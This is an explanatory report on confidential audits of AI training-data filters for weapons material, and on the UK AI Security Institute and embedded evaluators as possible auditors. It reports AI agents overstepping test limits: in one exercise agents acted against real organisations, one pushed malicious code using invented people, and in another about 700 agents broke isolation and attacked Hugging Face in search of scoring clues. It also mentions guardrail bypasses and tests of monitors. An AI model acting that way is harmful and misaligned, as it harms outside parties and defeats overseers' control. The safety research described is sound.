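# Confidential third-party audits of AI training data and the filters applied to it

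## What an audit of training data would have to check

The developer of a large language model, meaning the company or group that trains it, gathers web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code into a training corpus. The model learns by predicting this text one token at a time, and is adjusted slightly after each attempt. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses trillions of tokens. Some may come from documents that would help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Some developers say they remove such hazardous data before training begins, but outsiders usually can't check this because they can see neither the corpus nor the filter.

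A confidential audit would let someone test what a developer says about its training data. The auditor might be a firm, a non-profit, a regulator or a court's own expert, and would inspect the data and code, report a conclusion and keep the rest secret. The checks the auditor needs to make depend on how developers assemble a corpus, which takes more steps than "trained on the internet" suggests.

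### From web crawl to training run

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. It is the report on the model family of that name from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and code. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Deduplication then removed exact copies, then near-copies, then passages that recurred across pages, leaving 9.7 billion. Finally, two small classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) labelled every page by topic and quality.

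Academic PDFs went through a separate pipeline of text extraction, deduplication and a check for personal information, which reduced 238 million files to 108 million. Code, mathematics and encyclopedia text came from other collections. The combined pool held 9.31 trillion tokens. The team drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from it, after training many tiny models to find out which proportions worked best. The chosen mix was weighted heavily towards science and software. The team also dropped the worst web pages and repeated the best, up to seven times in the example it gives. Two shorter stages followed pretraining, one (midtraining) on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and one on long documents.

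A developer that wants to remove weapons material would use the least compute by running a hazard filter after deduplication, which removes three quarters of the web pages that pass the simple rules. But a single filter at that point can miss hazardous text, so an audit would have to check other stages too. The Olmo team finished its PDFs well after its other sources, and a filter that had already run on the web text would have missed them, though scientific papers are an obvious place to look for dangerous biology. Mixing can multiply an error, because a hazardous paper that the filter misses may appear several times in the final text if it scores well on quality. Midtraining uses its own data, which must be filtered separately. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for downloadable models, describes a pipeline that covers both pretraining and midtraining. Synthetic text, which one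 model writes for another to learn from, can reintroduce what the filter removed if the writer model has knowledge of weapons. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, can also reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one of the few claims about filtering that include numbers. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their filter scored each document for harmfulness and dropped those above a threshold.

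The team tried six ways of scoring documents. The cheapest looked for names from a list of worrying terms. The most expensive methods used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, and one of them gave it written rules about what counts as harmful. A much smaller model, which the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples, fell between them in cost. The team had no documents already known to be harmful or harmless on which to compare the methods, so it had Sonnet write them. For the harmless set, Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. For the harmful set, a version of Sonnet that does not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Sonnet with written rules scored highest, with an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, explained below) of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet cost too much to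 run over the whole corpus, so the team used the small model to scan it.

The team then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, adding examples from a larger pool to keep the two datasets the same size. Accuracy on WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The reported 33% reduction refers to the margin over guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly at that threshold, and the mathematics results were noisy.

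The effect is modest, and the model did poorly on the subject even without filtering. A filter that failed is more useful to an auditor. When the team added the Sonnet classifier as a second step after the small one, the filtered model did slightly better on weapons questions than the unfiltered one. This two-step filter had the better F1 score, so an auditor who relied on that score alone would have chosen the worse filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they had tested on.

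### What the auditor would have to establish

Chen and colleagues don't name any released model trained on the filtered data, so their post describes only a method. But suppose Anthropic claimed that it had trained a particular Claude model on data filtered this way.

The auditor would first check whether the filtering pipeline exists as the company describes it, including the classifier, the examples used to build it, the written definition of harm and the threshold. The post gives a threshold of 0.939, but an engineer can quickly change this setting in working code. The auditor would then check for records showing that the filter ran on every source at every training stage, looking most closely at sources that were added late or by another route.

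An audit would have to measure both the filter's recall and its precision. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Neither is enough alone, because a filter could achieve perfect recall by removing every document, or perfect precision by removing a single hazardous one. F1 combines the two into one figure, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), but filters with different recall can have the same F1. For example, an F1 of 0.94 is consistent with a filter that misses 6% of hazardous documents, and also with one that misses 11% but removes no harmless documents.

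An audit would also have to check the proportion of harmful documents in the test set, because precision depends on it. In a hypothetical corpus of a billion documents, of which 100,000 (one in 10,000) are hazardous, a filter with 94% recall would miss 6,000. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents, it would delete about ten million of them, and its precision would be below 1%, even if it had performed well on a test set with many harmful examples. Chen and colleagues read samples of what their filter flagged and found the right sort of material, which is encouraging about precision. Measuring recall requires searching the documents the filter let through, and they give no recall figure for real documents.

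An audit would have to check a filter's threshold, because the same description can fit filters that remove very different amounts of text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for weapons text. They ranked documents by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-scoring ones, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens. To pick out medical documents for testing, they used a stricter threshold that selected only the top 5% of tokens. A developer could filter at either threshold and truthfully describe it as "filtering out medical text", though the first removes four times as much as the second.

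Even a small amount of hazardous data left after filtering may matter a lot. In the same experiments, a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only some 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Going by its training recipe, that is roughly 0.0005% of what it had seen in pretraining. A model learns more efficiently from an adversary's concentrated fine-tuning than from stray pages scattered through a corpus, so the figure doesn't translate directly into a tolerable number of misses. But it does suggest that an auditor should report the amount of hazardous data that remains, not only the percentage removed.

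Some of that remainder may not look like hazardous documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which also studied medical text, found that only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, while a document-level classifier labelled 18% of documents medical. The documents in between contain some medical tokens but were not labelled medical. A filter that keeps or drops whole documents must either remove many useful pages or let fragments of the target subject through, and an auditor who counts only hazardous documents will miss those fragments.

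Last, the auditor would have to show that the released model was trained on the inspected data. This is hard even when the developer cooperates. The Olmo team, for example, describes the training mixes it publishes as reconstructions of the data its training runs sampled. Tests that infer training data from a model's answers help somewhat, but they cannot replace records made during training.

### Four kinds of access

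Most writing on AI audits classifies access by how much of the finished model the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for sending queries and reading the outputs, "grey-box" for a limited view of the internals, and "white-box" for full access to the model's workings, including the ability to fine-tune it. Even white-box access typically leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. Casper and colleagues put data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and internal test results.

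This heading is too broad for a claim about filtering, because reading a description of a filter is very different from searching the text that passed through it. It helps to divide the heading into four parts.

| Access | What it can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | What the developer says it did, in enough detail to check later | Whether it happened |
| Filter code | Whether the filter exists, and how it scores documents the auditor brings | Whether it ran on every source |
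| Samples or queries | Precision, and recall for fairly common hazards | Rare hazards, and whether the samples are representative |
| Full corpus | Coverage, and a direct search for what remains | Whether the released model learned from this corpus |

Auditors can check a lot without taking away a copy of the model or its training data. Casper and colleagues discuss an arrangement in which auditors write tests using mock versions of the model and data, and the developer then runs those tests on the real versions. For a corpus, the auditor could write a search and receive the number of matches. Casper and colleagues also suggest having auditors work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, under confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors.

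Some people doubt that auditors need so much access. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising algorithm auditor disputes the limitations of black-box auditing listed by Casper and colleagues. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the trade-off in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They found that more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model for estimating unfairness between groups, but that depth of access was decisive for catching a developer that passes off false answers as the model's own. The sceptics have a point about audits of behaviour, but a filtering claim is about what the developer did before the model existed. A weak score on weapons questions could equally come from a small model, later safety training or a model that performs below its ability. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box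 GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside assessors need the lineage of the training data as well as the model's internals, and note that European medical-device assessments often include a review of training data already.

### What public summaries leave out

Developers publish some information about their training data, partly because the law now requires it. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for its contents. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the obligation exists for transparency and to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The obligation was not created out of concern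 about weapons.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It lists its sources as Common Crawl, licensed data, its own crawler, user data, physical texts and synthetic data, some of it from unreleased Anthropic models. The template includes a question about removing illegal content, which Anthropic answers in one sentence that mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". The answer doesn't mention a filter for weapons knowledge, and it wouldn't necessarily have to, because a published virology paper can be hazardous but legal. Anthropic (2026) states on its transparency pages that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for its recent models, which is almost word for word what it wrote about Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

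Other companies do no better on the whole. In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, researchers gave the summaries they found mostly a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. According to *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, the Commission will not audit content, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

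California's law, in force since January 2026, requires only a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories, including filtering. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the early disclosures vague and doubts that more detail would fix them, because developers describe a messy series of decisions afterwards as if it had been orderly. Audits that rely on documents could have the same problem. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the data for its open-weights model with the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. The statement names a released model, which Chen and colleagues don't, but it includes no measurements.

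### Why developers keep the data closed

Companies most readily cite trade secrecy as their reason for keeping training data confidential, and the concern is real. The Olmo team trained swarms of small models to choose its data mix, and a rival who could read a commercial developer's recipe could skip that work. The AI company xAI has challenged California's law, arguing in part that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court denied the challenge in March 2026 and, as Orr reports, xAI is appealing. Personal data is a separate problem. A corpus can include chats that users agreed to share for training, but those users may not have agreed to let a stranger read them.

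A filter is also less effective when people know how it works. Developers crawl the open web, so anyone with the keyword list and the threshold could write a dangerous page that gets through. The rejected documents are even more sensitive, because anyone who obtained them would have a ready-made collection of material on building weapons.

These arguments against publication are good, but they are much weaker against a confidential inspection. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors for leaks to competitors, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. Keeping an audit secret from the public does not remove the legal risk, however. Copyright suits have given developers a reason to say little about their data, and an auditor looking for weapons text might find pirated books. That finding could hurt the company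 in court no matter who made it.

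## The UK AI Security Institute as research partner and possible auditor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is an obvious candidate to carry out these inspections. It is a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading models before release and works with AI companies on safety. Its staff have also helped build a filter for weapons-related text and train models on the text that passed it. But AISI has no legal power to see anyone's training data, and in an audit its staff might have to judge methods they helped to invent.

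### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

AISI produced *Deep Ignorance* with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. The team published the study in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Seven of the ten authors list AISI as an affiliation, including Stephen Casper, who also led the paper on black-box access. The team wanted to know whether a model trained without certain biology material would still lack that knowledge after release. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and fine-tune them and the developer cannot withdraw them.

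The filter has two steps. In the first, the team used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to list key terms from 24,453 documents that the makers of the WMDP test had collected as examples of text a safe model should forget. A simple program then searched the whole corpus for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them passed without further checks, which was the case for 91.58% of pretraining documents and 90.64% of midtraining documents. The team gives the threshold for further checks once as "two or more" terms and once as "more than two". Anyone can find out which is correct by reading the code the team released, but if a developer kept its code private, only an auditor with access to it could check.

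In the second step, the team used a small classifier called ModernBERT to select which of the flagged documents to remove. They fine-tuned it on 198,184 examples. Experts labelled the biology documents in this set, and a language model labelled the general text. The team filtered for "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself, rather than recipes for weapons.

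For both main filtered models, the team filtered the pretraining data with the keyword search alone, removing every flagged document, or 8.42% of the total. It did the same with one model's midtraining data and removed 9.36%. The team applied the classifier only to the other model's midtraining data, where it reduced the share removed to 4.96%. A developer could truthfully describe such a system as a two-stage filter even though the second stage had no part in choosing which pretraining documents to remove. The share of text removed is probably larger than the share of documents, because a long document has more chances to contain two of the listed terms.

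The classifier cleared nearly half of the midtraining documents that the keyword search had flagged, so if it was right, the keyword search alone had a precision of about 53% on midtraining data. The team accepted this imprecision deliberately, and "erred on the side of over-filtering" to miss fewer hazardous documents. Recall is harder to estimate, because the classifier never processes the nine-tenths of documents that the keyword search lets through. A hazardous document with unusual vocabulary, or in a language the keyword list doesn't cover, would go straight into training.

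The computation required is a poor reason not to filter. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the size of the corpus, not the model.

### How the filtered models held up

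The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. These models are small by current standards, and the team stopped training them once they reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because the team found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the same questions. An auditor who judged a filter by the raw score could be measuring how well a model guesses. The team made two harder versions of the test. The first left out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did worse on it than the unfiltered model, as intended, but a rival safeguard called circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge further. Circuit breaking is applied after pretraining and disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful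 subjects. In the second version, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no visible loss in general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

When the team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP documents, filtering had a clear advantage over circuit breaking. The advantage lasted for all 10,000 steps, a total of about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

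This seems to conflict with Glarou and Jaggi's finding that a little fine-tuning on medical papers undid a filter. But they measured how well a model predicts such papers, and a model might learn a field's vocabulary and style long before it can answer an expert's questions. An auditor who calls a filter "durable" would need to specify the measure used.

The filter did not help when the dangerous information was in the prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made their answers worse, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a helpful abstract. Even a perfect audit of the training data would therefore cover only what the model had learned from it, not what the model could do with a paper supplied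 in the prompt. In partial defence of filtering, the team points out that a person who can search for the paper could also read it.

An outside auditor would probably raise another weakness in the study. The keyword list, the fine-tuning attack and the questions with abstracts all came from the same collection of WMDP documents. The results are therefore good evidence about text that resembles those documents, but much weaker evidence about other hazardous text, such as an old laboratory manual or a forum thread.

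None of this was an audit. The web text came from a public dataset, and the team released its data, code and models. No company had made a claim for AISI to check, and AISI's own staff helped design the filter and run the tests. The team did describe the gap that an audit would fill. It wrote that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

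### Eighty dollars to restore a protein model

AISI published a less encouraging result in October 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied the ESM-2 family of models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of the amino acid sequences that make up proteins. They removed viral proteins from the pretraining data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

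The filter made the models worse at filling gaps in viral proteins, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds, but they largely kept their performance on other proteins. The loss was greatest for viruses that infect humans, as a safety team would want, and it grew with model size.

But fine-tuning on sequences from the removed viral families restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost only about 80 dollars of time on H100 chips. The failed attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 34 chip-hours, which would cost roughly the same at rental prices of a few dollars an hour. The results may differ because protein models are tested on something very close to their training task, as Glarou and Jaggi's models were, while exam questions about biology demand more. Whatever the reason, an auditor could not apply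 a conclusion about durability from one kind of model to another.

The price of fine-tuning matters less for a closed model, because its developer controls who may fine-tune it and on what. For an open-weight protein model, an auditor could confirm that the developer had removed every viral sequence from the training data, but this would reveal little about the risk after release, when others could fine-tune the model on those sequences.

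### Access by invitation

AISI can see things that the public can't. AISI's *Incident Report*, about a testing accident in July 2026, describes running Anthropic and OpenAI models with their cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers block attempts to use a model for hacking, and neither company sells the models without them. AISI has also attacked the internal monitors of frontier AI companies to look for weaknesses. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

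This is a lot of trust, but it extends only to finished models and the safeguards around them. None of these tests requires access to the training corpus, and AISI does not mention training data when it describes its access in the incident report. Unlike an agreement for model tests, one covering a corpus would have to specify which sources and training stages AISI could inspect, whether its staff could write their own searches, and what they could take away.

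AISI also cannot make a company act on its findings. In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the guardrails of Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, before launch. The peer said that some of these could draw out instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. If AISI found that a developer's filter had missed virology papers, the developer would be equally free to proceed.

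### The White House request

The weakness of voluntary access became plain on 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models before release. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, reports that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Stan (2026) quotes another reason in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*: "Because they're American companies".

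The companies did not resist. Citing Politico, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, after the request. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times interpreted the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

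Seventeen days can be all the time a model tester has between a finished model and its release. Losing access for that long could do more damage to an audit of training data, because developers add sources and change filter thresholds while a project is under way. An auditor shut out for two weeks in the middle could not vouch for what went into the corpus during that time unless the developer's records were good enough to reconstruct it.

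The United States has its own institute, which would not face this obstacle. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its new mandate makes it industry's main government contact for testing. It also develops voluntary standards, assesses foreign AI systems, and evaluates risks to national security, including biological and chemical weapons. CAISI has worked with AISI, for example on a joint evaluation of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

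CAISI is much smaller than AISI. The Star put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $10 million and AISI's backing at £360 million (about $480 million), though the British figure may cover several years. The American institute is better placed legally and politically, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and the US government has no reason to treat CAISI as a foreign tester. But its mandate rests on voluntary agreements with developers, so CAISI could not use that mandate to demand a corpus either. It is also both a partner and a tester, and it sits in a department whose main job is to promote American industry.

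### The July 2026 incident

A developer deciding whether to show AISI its most dangerous data would also ask how well AISI guards its own systems. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Researchers had run a hacking exercise for AI agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but the project's human maintainer refused.

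AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it and found no evidence of real harm, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

It would be unfair to call this a leak. The agents never broke out of their test environment into AISI's other systems, and a room for inspecting a corpus would presumably have no internet connection. But three days is enough time to copy a collection of weapons-relevant papers, and general security monitoring that catches a problem afterwards would not be enough to protect them. AISI has promised live monitoring and tighter network controls. Its openness about the incident also counts in its favour, as does its plan for an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, although the two were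 still settling the review's scope when AISI published its account. OpenAI thanked AISI for how it handled the incident and said it looked forward to working together further.

### What Parliament has asked for

In November 2026, British MPs addressed the question of legal powers in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The committee praises AISI's work but states that the institute "is not a regulator". The MPs warn that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

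Two of the ten gaps bear directly on filtering: the lack of statutory powers for "model access" and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. A law that closed only the first might do nothing for an audit of training data, because a right to test a model does not include a right to read its training data. A law that closed the second would suit such an audit better, since "we removed weapons material before training" is a safety claim that no test of the model can fully verify. A law that closed a third gap, on controls over internal deployment, training and containment, could also cover the audit if Parliament wrote it broadly.

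Any such law would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make inspection a condition of selling a model in Britain, but after the events of September it would have to expect objections from the US government, and a company might prefer to delay its British launch.

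The government has not committed to giving AISI binding regulatory functions. When a peer asked about this in October 2025, Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach suits filtering poorly, because developers filter training data long before anyone uses the model. The government's tone had shifted a little by September 2026, when the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

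### Can a partner also be the judge?

The code for the *Deep Ignorance* filter is public, so a developer could adopt the filter and AISI could then audit the result. Accountants have independence rules to stop a firm from auditing its own work, and this audit would raise a similar concern. The main danger is honest error. AISI's auditors would probably use the same definition of hazardous biology and similar test documents, so if the filter's keyword list missed some type of document, their test might well miss it too.

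A subtler concern is that researchers who have called filtering promising may want it to succeed. AISI's record is reassuring here. *Deep Ignorance* reports its failures at length, including an attempt to teach models false biology that often raised their scores on the test, and AISI later published the protein study with its 80-dollar cost figure. But both studies were of open research models, so the bad results did not embarrass any company AISI depends on.

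That dependence is probably the most serious problem. A developer that dislikes a critical finding can withhold its next model from AISI, and AISI's staff know this. Even if they never soften a finding, they could avoid asking for things a company might refuse, especially training data.

AISI also has obligations to the government. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to MPs from a letter in which AISI had warned him that companies were using AI to build their next models (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). An institute that advises ministers in this way may find it awkward to issue a damning verdict on a company the government is courting. Parliament offers some counterweight, though not always promptly. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to AISI's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost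 two months. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

The case for letting AISI do both jobs is still strong. Its researchers are among the very few people outside the companies who have built a filter, run it on hundreds of billions of tokens and then attacked the resulting models, so they will know where to look for mistakes. Developers already trust AISI with models whose protections are off. As a government body, it can put its staff through security clearance, and it may know things about weapons programmes that a private firm could not be told. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises AI safety claims for resting entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors the companies choose. AISI avoids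 part of this problem because it is publicly funded and doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests.

The simplest way to separate the roles would be for AISI to keep anyone who had designed a filter, or advised a developer on one, out of the audit, and to have the audit team report to someone else. Recusal has limits, though. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers whether a conflict could ever be too significant for recusal to manage. She was writing about ARIA, a public agency that funds research, whose chair had taken a senior role at Anthropic. AISI's difficulty would be more practical, because if everyone who had worked on filtering stepped aside, the audit would lose much of the expertise that made AISI attractive as an auditor.

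Splitting the work between organisations looks more promising. AISI could define hazardous data and keep a set of test documents secret so that the developer could not tune its filter to them. A separate auditor, perhaps one of the non-government assessors that now work inside AI companies, would inspect the corpus, add its own test documents and sign the conclusion. The Federation's proposed clearinghouse, which would accredit and fund evaluators, could choose and pay the auditor instead of the developer doing so. The auditor would need the right to publish its conclusion without the developer's consent, and should disclose any help AISI had given with the filter.

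A statutory right of access would deal with the fear of losing access to the next model, but not with shared blind spots. It might also make engineers less candid with AISI. They will often show a research partner an experiment that went wrong, like Chen and colleagues' two-step filter, but they might hesitate to show the same result to an inspector who could block a release.

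## Assessors embedded in AI companies in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI started letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, on company equipment, where they can see internal systems that earlier testers rarely saw. If an outsider soon inspects a commercial training corpus for weapons material, it may well be one of these assessors. Like AISI, they are there by invitation. Their first assignments are about how models behave and how fast models are improving, and none covers what a filter removed from the training data.

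Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the usual argument for embedding assessors, that testers who see only the final version of a model miss problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, but the argument also applies well to training data, because filtering mistakes happen early and are hard to see in the finished model.

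In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in evaluators who would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and would look at "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Filtering out weapons text is a safety practice and part of a training pipeline, so the pledge, read literally, covers it.

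### METR at Anthropic

The first arrangement is with METR, the non-profit that is also due to review AISI's testing accident. METR already had some experience of this kind of work from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, with company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

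It is unclear whether this access includes the training corpus. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. That suggests METR could be allowed to see training information, but it is much weaker evidence than a stated right to search the corpus or read the filter's code. Access equal to the risk team's would include the corpus only if the risk team can read it.

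METR's first assessment was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not about its training data or filters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The assessors held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. An audit of a filter would need different records, and probably different people. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group that would be a more natural choice for judging virology papers, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish.

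### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, the company announced its first agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive "source code, training and evaluation data", depending on what each evaluation needs. These general terms sound promising for a data audit, since an auditor would need those things to examine a filter. But OpenAI also says that the first assessments focus on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use, and the assignments are specific to those topics.

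| Assessor | Subject | Data and records named in the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, "relevant training data", test results, records of changes to training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts of training and test runs, monitoring records |
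| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying models' internal workings | Model internals |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit of training data, because one of the claims Apollo will check is that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. To check it, Apollo would probably examine reinforcement learning tasks, not the trillions of tokens of web text used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning is a later kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. None of the four assignments mentions a pretraining corpus, filter code or weapons-related text. Under these terms, no assessor will check OpenAI's statement that it filtered the data for its open-weights model.

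Transluce may ask for more access during its six weeks, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An auditor of a filter should insist on the same term, so that readers know which data sources the auditor asked to see and was refused. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access, though again to study alignment tests.

Restrictions on talking to staff would probably hurt a data audit more than a test of a model. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. She said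 employees "help you find your blind spots". If a team added a batch of scientific papers after the filter had run, as could easily have happened with the Olmo team's late PDFs, an engineer would probably remember even if the documentation didn't mention it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

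### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had tried a smaller version of this arrangement in the summer. In July it ran a hacking test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. OpenAI then invited three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done.

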